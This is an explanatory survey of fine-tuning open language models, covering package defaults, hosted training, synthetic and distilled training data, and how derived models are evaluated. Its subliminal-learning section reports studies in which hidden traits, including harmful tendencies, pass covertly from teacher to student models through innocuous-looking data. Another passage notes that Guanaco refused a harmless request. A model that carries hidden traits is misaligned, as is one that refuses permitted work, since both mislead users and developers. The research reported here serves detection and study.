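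## Fine-tuning packages and hosted training services

Most developers who fine-tune an open model use free packages rather than write the training program themselves. Hosted services provide the GPUs as well. The packages supply a default for every setting the developer doesn't change, including the learning rate and which layers get an adapter. LoRA's results depend heavily on these settings, so a package's defaults can affect the quality of the adapted model.

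### One run through the open software

Developers commonly fine-tune models with packages from Hugging Face, which also runs the Hub, a website where people publish models and datasets. Transformers loads the base model, PEFT (parameter-efficient fine-tuning) attaches the adapters, and TRL runs the training. The example in Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, the manual page for supervised fine-tuning, takes about a dozen lines of code. The developer names a model and a dataset and passes a LoRA configuration, which can set the rank, α and the layers to adapt.

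TRL also has to turn conversations into plain text. A dataset stores a conversation as a list of messages, each labelled with its writer. A chat template, a short piece of code that usually comes with the model, joins the messages into one text and inserts special tokens where each turn begins and ends. The model learns from these tokens when to start answering and when to stop. Anyone who runs the trained model needs the same template, or the model will receive text in a layout it was not trained on.

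When training ends, the developer saves the adapter and can upload it to the Hub with one more command. A user who downloads the adapter also needs the base model. The developer can instead merge the adapter into the base model and publish the result, which loads in any program that supports the base model.

Other packages build on this software or compete with it. Unsloth and Axolotl run on top of TRL. Unsloth runs the calculations up to twice as fast, according to the TRL manual, and uses up to 70 percent less GPU memory. Axolotl lets the user describe a whole run in one configuration file. LLaMA-Factory offers a web interface for people who would rather not write code, and relies on TRL for DPO and PPO.

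OpenRLHF and verl are built for reinforcement learning across many GPUs. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026) compares them with the company's own package, TRL. OpenRLHF supports PPO, GRPO and two simpler methods, with LoRA or QLoRA. The verl package offers more algorithms, and its developers have tested it on a model with 671 billion parameters, but it supports LoRA but not QLoRA. Both need Ray, a system for distributing work between machines, whereas TRL can run on a single GPU. Some of the ratings in the comparison are the TRL developers' own judgements.

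TRL reached version 1.0 on 31 March 2026, when it had more than 75 training methods and 3 million downloads a month. Installing Unsloth or Axolotl also installs TRL, which adds to its download count. LLaMA-Factory had only 25,600 monthly downloads but nearly four times as many GitHub stars as TRL.

### A Turkish reasoning model

Bingöl and Türkoğlu (2026), in *TÜDÜM*, describe a run with this software at Ankara University. They started from Qwen3.5-27B, which Alibaba had already post-trained to write out its reasoning before answering. On hard questions in Turkish, the model tended to switch to English for its reasoning. They wanted it to reason in Turkish so that Turkish users could follow how it reached its answer.

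For the supervised stage, the team assembled 15,991 examples of Turkish reasoning, about 60 percent in mathematics and 32 percent in science. Another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote the mathematics solutions. Of 12,368 solutions, they kept the 9,566 that were in Turkish, had the right answer and were not duplicates.

They trained a rank-64 adapter with Unsloth and TRL on four Nvidia H200 GPUs. They set α to 64 and the learning rate to 0.0002, and allowed texts of up to 32,768 tokens. They made five passes over the data in batches of 16, or about 5,000 updates. At the standard 16 bytes per parameter, full fine-tuning would have needed 432 GB of memory, not counting activations, while the 16-bit base weights take up only 54 GB.

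The second stage used a form of GRPO on mathematics problems alone. To avoid problems on which every answer would earn the same reward, the researchers first had a smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, attempt each problem 12 times. They removed 1,652 problems that it never solved and 531 that it always solved, which left 2,339. This filter saves computing, but a 4-billion-parameter model is a rough guide to what a 27-billion-parameter model can do. Some discarded problems may have been hard enough to teach the larger model something, and some that remained may have been too easy for it.

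The policy generated eight answers to each problem. An answer earned 1 point for being correct, up to 0.5 for Turkish text and 0.25 for the right format, and lost up to 0.2 for being too long. The program normalised each reward separately before combining them. Bingöl and Türkoğlu do not name the package they used for this stage or say whether they trained an adapter in it.

| Test | Original model | After SFT | After 50 steps of RL |
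|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 82.2% | 78.9% | 86.7% |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 74.4% | 67.8% | 72.2% |
| Turkish MMLU (knowledge) | 82.3% | 79.5% | 79.4% |
| GPQA (science) | 73.1% | 71.6% | 67.8% |
| HumanEval (code) | 89.4% | 84.1% | 87.8% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 88.6% | 72.9% | 74.9% |
| Average | 81.7% | 75.8% | 78.1% |

Supervised training lowered the model's average score by nearly six points and its instruction-following score by almost 16. Reinforcement learning recovered some of the loss, mostly in mathematics and code, but lowered the science score further. Even the best result, a gain of 4.5 points over the original model on AIME, is weak evidence of progress, because each competition has 30 problems and the gain amounts to little more than one of them. The researchers also picked step 50 from six checkpoints because it had the highest average on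 these same tests.

The reasoning did become much shorter. On AIME 2024, the average response fell from 7,163 to 4,202 words, and the share of attempts in which the model ran out of room while still reasoning fell from 15.6 to 2.2 percent. Bingöl and Türkoğlu point out that the training examples had a length limit, so the model may have copied their brevity as well as their language. They report that the model now reasons mostly in Turkish, but give no figure. They tried only one supervised recipe, so it is unclear whether the examples, the learning rate or the five training passes caused most of the decline in instruction following.

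### How defaults spread

The Turkish team chose a learning rate ten times TRL's default of 0.00002 for supervised training. That default is in the usual range for full fine-tuning, but the manual recommends about 0.0001 for adapters. Adding an adapter does not change the default, so a developer who turns on LoRA and leaves the other settings alone trains at a fifth of the recommended rate. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Primer* reports that people often keep their old learning rate when they switch to LoRA, and then conclude that LoRA works poorly.

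TRL also cuts each training example after 1,024 tokens by default. With reasoning examples thousands of words long, the cut would remove the final answer and the token that marks the end of the turn, so the model would train only on the opening of each solution.

The dataset's format also affects which text the model learns to predict. If each example consists of a prompt and a completion, TRL trains the model only on the completion. If the same text is stored as a list of messages, TRL by default trains the model to predict the user's messages too.

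If the developer does not specify which layers to adapt, PEFT defaults to the query and value matrices, according to its manual's page on LoRA. Hu and colleagues usually adapted the same pair in 2021. Adapting every linear layer takes one extra setting. TRL's guide to reproducing the Thinking Machines experiments uses that setting, and recommends rank 256 for supervised training and ranks from 1 to 32 for reinforcement learning. TRL's developers tested the advice with a rank-1 adapter on a 3-billion-parameter model for 500 steps. The average reward followed the same curve as in full fine-tuning when LoRA's learning rate was ten times as high.

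A bad default can have a large effect. In Sun and colleagues' PPO experiment, the default α of 1 lowered the win rate by about six points. Copying a setting from another recipe can also cause problems if the package scales adapters differently. With the Turkish team's rank and α, the usual scaling factor α/r is 1. Packages that offer rank-stabilised LoRA have a switch that changes the factor to α/√r, which is 8 here. With Adam, this acts much like raising the learning rate eightfold.

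Practitioners disagree about which scaling is the better default. In *RL Learning with LoRA*, the developer kalomaze kept α fixed in the reinforcement learning package prime-rl and found that higher ranks learned more slowly over about 15 steps. Dividing α by √r instead of r evened out the gradients. Thinking Machines had seen nearly identical early learning curves at every rank with the usual division by r. The difference may come from the training setups, but neither tested the other's setup.

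Mistakes in chat templates are hard to notice because training still runs and the loss still falls. In some Qwen base models, the chat template's end-of-turn token differs from the tokenizer's end-of-text token. The TRL manual tells developers to set the end-of-text token by hand for Qwen2.5-1.5B, because otherwise the trained model may not stop after its answer.

According to Mintlify's copy of the TRL documentation, the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 templates omit the model's reasoning from every assistant turn except the last. This shortens long chats. During training, however, a conversation with three reasoned answers would lose the reasoning from the first two, and the model would learn to give those answers without reasoning first. In reinforcement learning with tools, if the program rebuilds the conversation after each tool call, the policy's earlier reasoning can also disappear, and the update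 then uses text that the policy did not write.

TRL now replaces these templates during training. By version 1.3, Hugging Face had added corrected training templates for Gemma, Phi-3 and one of the GLM models. Some other projects write separate formatting code for each model family. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* describes this as a continuing burden because every new model needs its own code. The article recommends keeping the policy's original tokens and never converting them to text and back.

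TRL's defaults can reach people who have never used TRL directly, through packages built on it. Hugging Face says that two of these, Unsloth and Axolotl, together have thousands of users, and that a changed default in TRL used to show up in their software at once. Version 1.0 therefore separates stable trainers, whose interface changes only under published rules, from experimental ones that can change at any time. This makes unexpected changes less likely, but it doesn't ensure that a default suits a particular job.

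### Training on rented machines with Tinker

Tinker, the hosted training service of Thinking Machines Lab, lets users make most of these choices and manages the hardware for them. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati introduces Tinker* reported that it launched in 2025 as a closed beta with Llama and Qwen models. The user writes a program that can run on a laptop without a GPU. It contains the data, the loss function and the training loop, and sends instructions to Tinker over the internet.

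Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker* lists four main functions, which compute gradients for a batch, use them to update the adapter, generate text and save the current state. In GRPO, for example, the user's program scores the answers and calculates their advantages, and Tinker does the rest. Baseten, another hosting company, offers functions with the same names, which makes it easier to move a training program between the two services.

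Tinker trains only adapters (with a default rank of 32), so many customers can share the same machines. A group of GPUs holds one base model and works in fixed rounds, which Thinking Machines Lab's *Under the Hood* calls clock cycles. In each round it processes batches for several adapters, often from different users. This helps with small batches, which suit LoRA. A batch of 16 examples would leave most of the hardware idle on its own, but it can run alongside other people's batches.

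Sharing slows training. A small batch takes as long as a large one because every user waits for the round to finish. A program uses three rounds per training step if it waits for the gradients before requesting the update, but only one if it sends both requests together.

Users pay by the token. These are some of the prices per million tokens in November 2026, from Thinking Machines Lab's *Models & Pricing*:

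| Model | Parameters | Used per token | Reading a prompt | Generating text | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 8 billion | $0.20 | $0.60 | $0.44 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 27 billion | $0.70 | $5.60 | $4.10 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 117 billion | 5 billion | $0.33 | $0.84 | $0.74 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 594 billion | 17 billion | $0.30 | $1.00 | $1.50 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | $6.00 | $25.00 | $32.00 |

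The last three are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Tinker charges for these models by the number of parameters used, so training Inkling 2 Small costs less than training a Qwen model a twentieth of its size. Training on longer texts costs more. For Qwen3.8-27B, raising the text length limit from 64,000 to 256,000 tokens increases the training price from $4.10 to $7.46.

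If the examples in the Turkish project's supervised stage averaged 8,000 tokens (an invented figure), five passes would total about 640 million tokens and cost about $2,600 at the Qwen3.8-27B price. The team could no longer train its original model, Qwen3.5-27B, on Tinker, because Thinking Machines Lab retired it and all the remaining Llama models from the service on 12 June 2026.

Customers can download their adapters and use them elsewhere. A sample listing in Thinking Machines Lab's documentation includes a 102 MB adapter and a 306 MB training checkpoint. The checkpoint is three times as large, as expected if it also stores Adam's two running averages for each parameter. One command converts an adapter to the PEFT format and publishes it on the Hub, with an automatically written description and labels for Tinker and LoRA.

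Some users skip the conversion. For example, hemlang's *Inkling Small Hemlock SFT LoRA*, an adapter that teaches one of the company's own models a programming language, is on the Hub in Tinker's raw format. The Hub cannot read the name of the adapter's base model, so it shows a message that the base model was not found.

A downloaded adapter is useful only if its base model is available too. When Inkling 2 Small came out on 6 November 2026, customers could adapt it through Tinker but could not download it. Thinking Machines Lab planned to release the weights the following week, after outside safety testing, according to The Tribune's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters*. Until then, customers depended on the company to run whatever they had trained. The operator of a hosted service can also refuse a job, which the makers of a free package cannot do.

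### Serving many adapters from one base model

To generate one token, a GPU running a trained model has to read all the model's weights from memory, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. Servers therefore handle many requests together, so that reading the weights once produces a token for each request. If 32 customers each have their own merged 7-billion-parameter model, the server cannot combine different customers' requests in this way, and the models take up 448 GB. One base model with 32 rank-8 adapters on the query and value matrices takes up about 14.3 GB.

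The adapters complicate batching because each request needs different small matrices. The server can still calculate Wx for the whole batch at once, since W is the same for everyone, but it then has to add the right BAx to each result. Doing this one adapter at a time would leave the GPU mostly idle, because each multiplication is tiny. *Punica*, by Lequn Chen and colleagues (2023), introduced a GPU program that groups the requests by adapter and performs their multiplications in a single operation. They measured 12 times the throughput of existing servers when handling multiple adapters, with a delay of only 2 milliseconds per token. The advantage depends on customers using different adapters, since an ordinary server can also batch requests for the same model.

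Thousands of adapters may not fit in GPU memory alongside the base model. *S-LoRA*, by Ying Sheng and colleagues (2023), keeps them in the computer's main memory and copies to the GPU only those needed for current requests. Adapters of different ranks share a pool of GPU memory with the stored context of each conversation, which reduces wasted space. Sheng and colleagues served thousands of adapters from one GPU, with up to four times the throughput of PEFT and of vLLM, which then had only basic support for adapters. vLLM has since added multi-adapter serving, so this comparison may no longer hold.

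Training choices can rule out this kind of serving. By default, prime-rl fully trains the output layer and the small normalisation layers alongside the adapters. kalomaze switched this off because only a pure LoRA adapter is guaranteed to work with vLLM's adapter serving. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Manage Checkpoints*, customers can choose between a merged model that runs by itself and an adapter for vLLM or SGLang, a similar server.

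## Training data written and ranked by other models

Training became cheap before data did. To make Alpaca, Taori and colleagues spent under $100 on computing and up to $500 on examples, which cost so little because a model wrote them. At an illustrative five minutes per answer and $15 an hour, paying people to write the 52,000 answers alone would have cost $65,000. LoRA further lowers the cost of training but not the cost of data. Outside developers have therefore turned to synthetic data, in which models write the examples, rank the answers or work through the reasoning that another model is meant to learn.

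### From 175 tasks to 52,000

*Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) used GPT-3 to write its own training data. The base model could barely follow instructions but could continue a list of them. The researchers and their labmates wrote 175 tasks, each with one worked example. A program repeatedly picked eight tasks, six written by people and two generated by GPT-3 in earlier rounds, and GPT-3 continued the list with new ones.

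GPT-3 then wrote an input and an output for each new task. For most tasks it wrote the input first, but in classification tasks this tended to produce inputs that shared one label. When the task was to detect grammatical errors, for example, GPT-3 usually wrote correct sentences. For classification, the program therefore had it write the label first and then an input to match. The program then discarded instructions that closely resembled existing ones or mentioned images, along with examples that paired one input with several outputs, and added the remaining tasks to the pool.

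This produced 52,445 instructions and 82,439 examples. One of the researchers checked 200 examples. The instruction made sense in 92 percent, the output was acceptable in 58 percent, and every part of the example was valid in 54 percent. Even so, training GPT-3 on this data raised its score on 119 unfamiliar language tasks from 6.8 to 39.9. The score measures overlap with a reference answer. An early InstructGPT model, trained on answers written by people, scored 40.8.

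Because so many answers in the data were wrong, GPT-3 probably learned mostly what a response should look like. Before this training, it usually produced irrelevant, repetitive text and did not stop where it should. Correct answers still helped, as the trained model did 10 percent better in human ratings when Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 rewrite the outputs. Expanding the data beyond about 16,000 instructions, by contrast, brought almost no improvement.

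To train Alpaca, Taori and colleagues started from the same 175 tasks but had text-davinci-003 write both the instructions and the answers. Training a model (the student) on the output of a stronger one (the teacher) is called distillation; GPT-3 had been trained on its own output. Alpaca's answers resembled its teacher's in style and were likewise shorter than ChatGPT's. OpenAI's terms prohibited customers from using its models' output to develop competitors, which was one reason the Stanford group restricted Alpaca to academic research.

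### How much ability a student copies

Alpaca's near-tie with its teacher suggested that anyone could copy a leading model for a few hundred dollars. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), with ChatGPT as the teacher. They collected ChatGPT answers that people had posted online, including about 50,000 conversations from the website ShareGPT, and fine-tuned GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA on up to 150 million tokens.

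About 70 crowd workers compared the answers to 255 prompts without knowing which model had written them. They rated roughly 70 percent of the best imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But the same kind of training made LLaMA worse at Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After broad ChatGPT data | After targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|
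| LLaMA, 7 billion | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA, 13 billion | 20 | 15 | 27 |

ChatGPT itself scored 31. The student models had mostly learned its style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA without this training did so 13 percent of the time and the most heavily trained version 81 percent. A second answer from ChatGPT was also a list 83 percent of the time. In one example, a student model explained a family of reinforcement learning algorithms with an overview, a list and a closing summary, as ChatGPT had, but got the content wrong. Crowd workers without specialist knowledge could easily miss such errors. The student models' answers also became more cautious, like ChatGPT's, and less toxic.

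The results in the last column of the table qualify the claim in the paper's title. Those models were trained on 6,000 short factual questions and answers that ChatGPT wrote, modelled on ten examples from the Natural Questions validation set. This training closed about a third of the gap to ChatGPT for the 7-billion-parameter model and more than half for the larger model. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a student can learn a specific skill this way, but that matching ChatGPT broadly would take far more data or a better base model. They also noted that they had tried only supervised training, and that using the teacher's judgements for reinforcement learning might work better.

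### GPT-4 in place of the labelers

A few months later, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) published a large set of such judgements in *UltraFeedback*. They took 63,967 instructions from six public datasets and, for each one, collected answers from four models drawn at random from a pool of 17 that ranged from Alpaca to GPT-4. GPT-4 read the four answers together and scored each from 1 to 5 for following the instruction, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, giving a reason for every score. This produced just over a million scores for 255,864 answers. GPT-4 also wrote a separate critique of every answer.

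To test whether these labels reflect what people prefer, the team trained a reward model on them and ran it on four datasets of human choices. On average, it picked the answer people preferred 66.8 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. For comparison, InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other about 73 percent of the time, though on different material. Adding human-labelled data to the training set raised the average to 71.0 percent, but most of the gain came on datasets whose training portions had been added. On the one dataset that neither version had trained on, accuracy rose only from 65.1 to 65.2 percent.

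In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) used UltraFeedback to train a chat model without human annotation. They began with the 7-billion-parameter Mistral and a collection of 1.47 million conversations written by GPT-3.5. A model trained on the whole collection made capitalisation errors and opened answers with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when asked how to clean a car. They filtered out such material, which left about 200,000 conversations for supervised fine-tuning.

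DPO needs pairs of preferred and rejected answers, so Tunstall and colleagues averaged GPT-4's four scores for each answer. The answer with the highest average became the preferred one. They picked the rejected one at random from the other three, so the second-best answer was as likely to be rejected as the worst. They chose this rule to make the pairs more varied and harder to tell apart. They then ran DPO with β = 0.1 for three passes over the data. Each training run took two to four hours on 16 A100s. They used full fine-tuning but expected LoRA to give similar results.

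Zephyr scored 7.34 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations, while Meta's Llama 2 Chat, a model ten times as large and trained with human feedback, scored 6.86. Llama 2 Chat led on AlpacaEval, with 92.7 percent to Zephyr's 90.6. GPT-4 judged both tests and had also supplied Zephyr's preference labels, so the scores partly measure how well Zephyr learned GPT-4's preferences. Zephyr remained much weaker than the proprietary models in mathematics and coding. The team had trained it only to be helpful and did not examine whether it gave harmful answers.

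### The human part of RLHF

People often use "RLHF" for any training on preferences, including training on labels that come from a model. Researchers who want to be precise call the latter reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The projects described so far differ in how much they relied on people:

| Project | Who wrote the example answers | Who or what judged answers in training |
|---|---|---|
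| InstructGPT | contractors | contractors |
| Sun and colleagues | text-davinci-003 | people, on 10,000 instructions |
| Zephyr | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Turkish reasoning model | DeepSeek-V3.2 for the mathematics | programs that checked the answer, language, format and length |

Sun and colleagues trained on Alpaca's machine-written examples, but their reward model came from human comparisons, so "RLHF" still describes their run. Human preferences influenced Zephyr only indirectly. People had written many of the prompts, and Cui and colleagues wrote the four criteria and described what each score meant. OpenAI had also trained GPT-4 on human feedback, so GPT-4's labels reflect to some extent what OpenAI's labelers preferred. Nobody who used UltraFeedback could inspect the labelers' judgements or question them about those judgements.

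When human labelers disagree at random, their errors partly cancel out in a large dataset. But if GPT-4 consistently overrates a certain kind of answer, collecting more of its labels will repeat the error, and every model trained on those labels can inherit it.

Tülu 3, which Nathan Lambert and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI published in November 2024, combines these methods in a recipe with open data and code. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 base models on about 939,000 examples, some written by people and many by models. For the preference stage, they collected answers from many models, including their own partly trained one, and had GPT-4o score them on UltraFeedback's four criteria before running DPO. Including the model's own answers reduces DPO's dependence on text that other models wrote. The last stage used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The institute followed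 a similar sequence for its Olmo 3 models a year later.

### Distilling the reasoning

From early 2025, developers could also download models that wrote out long chains of reasoning, and they began to use these as teachers. The procedure is similar to Alpaca's. The developer collects problems, has the teacher model solve them, filters the solutions, and fine-tunes the student model on the solutions that remain, including their reasoning.

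Filtering is easiest in mathematics. In the Turkish project, a program could check the mathematical solutions against known answers. For science and code, Bingöl and Türkoğlu used another model, Kimi-K2.5, to judge correctness, and they warn that some of its errors may remain in the data.

OpenThoughts is a much larger project of this kind. Its third dataset, released in 2025, contains 1.2 million solutions by Alibaba's QwQ-32B to problems in mathematics, code and science. The researchers compared several teacher models and found that training on QwQ-32B's solutions gave better results than training on DeepSeek-R1's, although R1 itself scored higher on the tests. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the data solved 53 percent of the problems on the 2025 AIME.

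This result differs from that of Gudibande's team, who found no improvement in problem solving from broad imitation, but it does not contradict it. The OpenThoughts data concentrates on a few subjects, like the targeted questions that worked in 2023, and the student is a far stronger base model than the first LLaMA. The data also includes the steps that lead to an answer, which most of the ChatGPT conversations left out. Distilling reasoning does not always help, however, as the Turkish model's lower test scores after supervised training showed.

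### Grading every token

A student trained on a teacher's solutions sees only text that the teacher wrote. When it later works alone, it has to continue from its own mistakes, which the training data did not contain. Reinforcement learning does train on the student's own answers, but an outcome reward gives a single verdict on an answer that may be thousands of tokens long. On-policy distillation combines the student's answers with detailed feedback. The student writes an answer, and the teacher scores each token in it:

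r_t = log π_T − log π

Here π_T is the probability that the teacher gives the student's token, and π is the student's own probability. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the score is −2.3. If the teacher gives it 0.6, the score is 0.18. This score is the KL penalty from PPO with the teacher in place of the reference policy, but used as the whole reward. Scoring is quick because the teacher does not have to generate any text.

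In *SRPO*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) used the same model as student and teacher. The model attempts a problem, learns whether it succeeded and writes a few bullet-point notes on what went right or wrong. It then answers the problem again without the notes, and the same model, given the notes, scores each token of that answer. The student gradually learns to work without the notes.

With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the team reported a score of 73.3 percent on the 2024 AIME, or 22 of 30 problems. They calculated that training took about 3.8 times less computation than GRPO, including the computation used to write the notes. That figure counts arithmetic operations, not hours or dollars, and comes from one team's comparison. The first stage of the method still needs a way to check the outcome.

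Liu and colleagues call this kind of reward "unhackable" because a high score always means that the teacher assigns the token a high probability. The student therefore can't exploit the quirks of a separate reward model, but it will still learn the teacher's errors.

The developer needs the teacher's probability for every token, which ChatGPT's API did not provide when Gudibande's team studied it. If the teacher's weights are open, the developer can compute these probabilities directly. The simplest version of this method also requires both models to split text into the same tokens, so a teacher from the same family as the student is easier to use.

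### Traits that pass through numbers

A student model trained on a teacher model's output can acquire traits the developer did not intend to pass on if both come from the same base model. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues told a model that it loved owls and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They removed anything that was not a properly formatted list, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining numbers. The copy named owls as its favourite animal far more often than before. A tendency towards harmful behaviour also passed through numbers, but the effect did not appear when teacher and student had different base models.

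Their explanation depends on the shared starting weights. Telling or training a model to love owls also slightly changes which numbers it produces. When a copy of the original model learns to produce those numbers, the changes to its weights can also make it more like the teacher in other ways. Cloud and colleagues proved a version of this for a single small training step.

Subliminal learning matters for open models because thousands of developers start from the same few bases. Fine-tuning a Qwen model on answers from another Qwen-derived model meets the main condition for the effect, and reading the data will not reveal the problem. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) trained a simple classifier to distinguish number lists written by a teacher model with a preference from ordinary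 lists, and it did hardly better than chance.

Van der Weijden and colleagues confirmed the original result for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and found that models pass on some traits much more strongly than others. After training on numbers from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump, Qwen named him in about 78 percent of its answers about politicians, compared with 0.06 percent after training on ordinary numbers. But models trained to prefer elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often. Chess moves carried preferences more weakly than numbers did. The effect was smaller in Google's Gemma and almost absent in Ministral 8B, and the researchers could not explain why.

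*Beyond Owls* (2026) describes an ability passing between models in the same way. Researchers trained a teacher model to count letters, then had it answer unrelated instructions from the Alpaca dataset. After fine-tuning on those answers, a student model's letter-counting score rose from 27.3 to 59.8 percent, compared with the teacher's 95.2 percent. The student could already do the task to some extent, so the experiment does not show that a wholly new skill can be passed on this way.

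In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that subliminal learning depends on how the student is fine-tuned. They repeated the animal experiments at different ranks. Qwen named wolves 9 percent of the time before training. After training on numbers generated by a wolf-loving model, it named them 50 percent of the time at rank 32 but only 10 percent at rank 512. With full fine-tuning, the effect disappeared. The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing text placed before a conversation. At rank 32, removing Qwen's usual system prompt during testing reduced the wolf answers from 50 to 13 percent.

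The evidence does not fully support the title. The strongest and most consistent results came from OpenAI's models, but Nief and colleagues could test only open models because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Their finding also offers little reassurance to people who adapt open models, because they commonly use LoRA at ranks from 8 to 64, where the effect was strongest.

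Training data may be contaminated even if the student shows no change. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) presents a method for reconstructing the teacher's hidden instruction from its output. The method recovered roughly what the teacher had been told, even from data that barely changed two Llama 3 students. Developers may eventually be able to screen datasets this way. For now, they can test the teacher directly. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that several measurements predict how much of a trait passes between copies of a model, but they overlap heavily. Once the researchers accounted for how strongly the teacher showed the trait, a more elaborate measurement of the student's internal activity added almost nothing to the prediction. Testing the teacher only works if the developer knows which trait to look for.

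## How derived models are evaluated

Reading the training data does not reveal everything a model has learned from it, so developers have to test the finished model. One common method is a fixed benchmark, a set of questions with known answers, such as MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. A program counts how many questions the model gets right. For open-ended requests, which have no single right answer, developers collect answers from two models and have a third model, the judge, pick the better answer. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins.

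The third method uses votes from the public instead of a judge. On Chatbot Arena, which began in 2023 as an academic project, anyone can enter a prompt, read two answers without knowing which models wrote them, and vote. Since not every pair of models is compared directly, the operators estimate a strength π for each model and assume that model i beats model j with probability π_i/(π_i + π_j). A model with a strength of 3 should beat one with a strength of 2 in 60 percent of votes. The published scores use a scale like that of chess ratings, where a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64 percent of the time.

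Evaluation methods can rank the same models very differently. Dettmers and colleagues trained adapters for the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on eight datasets. The one trained on FLAN v2, a large collection of language tasks, had the highest MMLU score, 63.9 percent, but did worst when GPT-4 judged its answers to ordinary chat prompts.

### Judging in both orders

Language models used as judges often prefer an answer because of its position. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports that most of the judges tested favoured the answer that came first.

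Suppose a judge compares models A and B on ten prompts. A's answer is clearly better on two and B's on four. The other four pairs are so close that the judge picks whichever answer comes first.

| Order | A wins | B wins | Ties | A's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's answer first | 6 | 4 | 0 | 60% |
| B's answer first | 2 | 8 | 0 | 20% |
| Both orders | 2 | 4 | 4 | 40% |

A developer who always puts A first would conclude that the weaker model is better. The usual correction, which *From Generation to Judgment* (2024) describes, is to judge every pair of answers twice, once in each order, and record a tie if the verdicts disagree. If a tie counts as half a win, A's win rate is 40 percent.

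The bias does not always favour the first answer. *BayesJudge* (2026) compares three newer judges on pairs of summaries. When the verdict depended on the order of the summaries, Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the second one in both orders in 87 percent of 908 cases, and GPT-4o-mini did so in 83 percent of 329. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only 142 such cases and picked the second summary in 48 percent of them.

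Swapping the order of the answers doubles the number of judgments and does not always help. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), swapping raised Gemini Flash's agreement with human raters by 4.7 points, but the gains for three other judges were too small to distinguish from chance. On a set of tricky pairs in which one answer was clearly right, swapping lowered accuracy by 3 to 13 points, because a judge that was right in one order and wrong in the other recorded a tie, which counted as an error.

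Swapping the order of the answers also doesn't remove judges' preference for long ones. The MT-Bench researchers padded 23 answers containing numbered lists with repetition. All the judges were susceptible to the padding, though GPT-4 was much less so than the others. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) cites earlier work that puts the length effect at typically 10 to 20 percent. AlpacaEval 2.0 adjusts its win rates for length. Without such an adjustment, a developer can raise a model's win rate by training it to write longer answers.

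### Guanaco's 99.3 percent

In 2023, Dettmers and colleagues used their 4-bit method, QLoRA, to fine-tune the largest LLaMA on about 9,000 examples from the volunteer project Open Assistant. They reported that the resulting chatbot, Guanaco, reached 99.3 percent of ChatGPT's performance on the Vicuna benchmark.

That benchmark has 80 prompts. For each one, GPT-4 read an answer from ChatGPT and one from Guanaco and gave each a score out of ten. The percentage is Guanaco's score divided by ChatGPT's. If ChatGPT had averaged 8.5 and Guanaco 8.44 (invented figures), the result would be 99.3 percent.

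The order of the answers mattered here too. Guanaco scored 96.7 percent when ChatGPT's answer came first and 101.9 percent when its own did, for an average of 99.3 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval was plus or minus 4.4 points. That is wide on this scale, because the 7-billion-parameter Guanaco, which fits on a phone, scored 87.0 percent and GPT-4, the best model of the time, scored 114.5 percent.

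Dettmers and colleagues raised several of the objections themselves. They doubted that a score of 8 means the same thing for different kinds of prompt, and recommended asking which of two answers is better. When GPT-4 compared answers this way on the 80 prompts, it ranked Guanaco above ChatGPT. ChatGPT came out slightly ahead on a larger set of 953 prompts, even though they came from the same project as Guanaco's training data.

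In the QLoRA paper, human raters and GPT-4 agreed only moderately on the ranking of the models and weakly on individual answers. The human raters placed the smallest Guanaco model third of eight, while GPT-4 placed it last. The paper's abstract warns that current chatbot benchmarks cannot be trusted to measure chatbots accurately, but its introduction describes Guanaco's result as "essentially closing the gap to ChatGPT on the Vicuna benchmark".

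Even a precise score of 99.3 percent would not have shown that Guanaco was as capable as ChatGPT. Two models with the same average score can be good at different things, and 80 prompts cover few of the things people use ChatGPT for. The judge also rates how good an answer looks, which depends only partly on whether it is correct. When the researchers asked who had popularised an obscure song, Guanaco confidently named the wrong singer. It also refused a harmless request to reverse the words in a sentence. Its MMLU score was 62.2 percent, slightly below the 63.4 percent of the LLaMA model it came from, so the training had not added general knowledge. Gudibande's team found the same pattern in models that imitated ChatGPT.

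### Contamination and private tests

A fixed benchmark overstates a model's ability if its questions were in the training data, a problem known as contamination. A derived model inherits any contamination from its base model, even if its own developer kept the questions out of any further training data. Testing the base model in the same way shows how much of the derived model's score was inherited.

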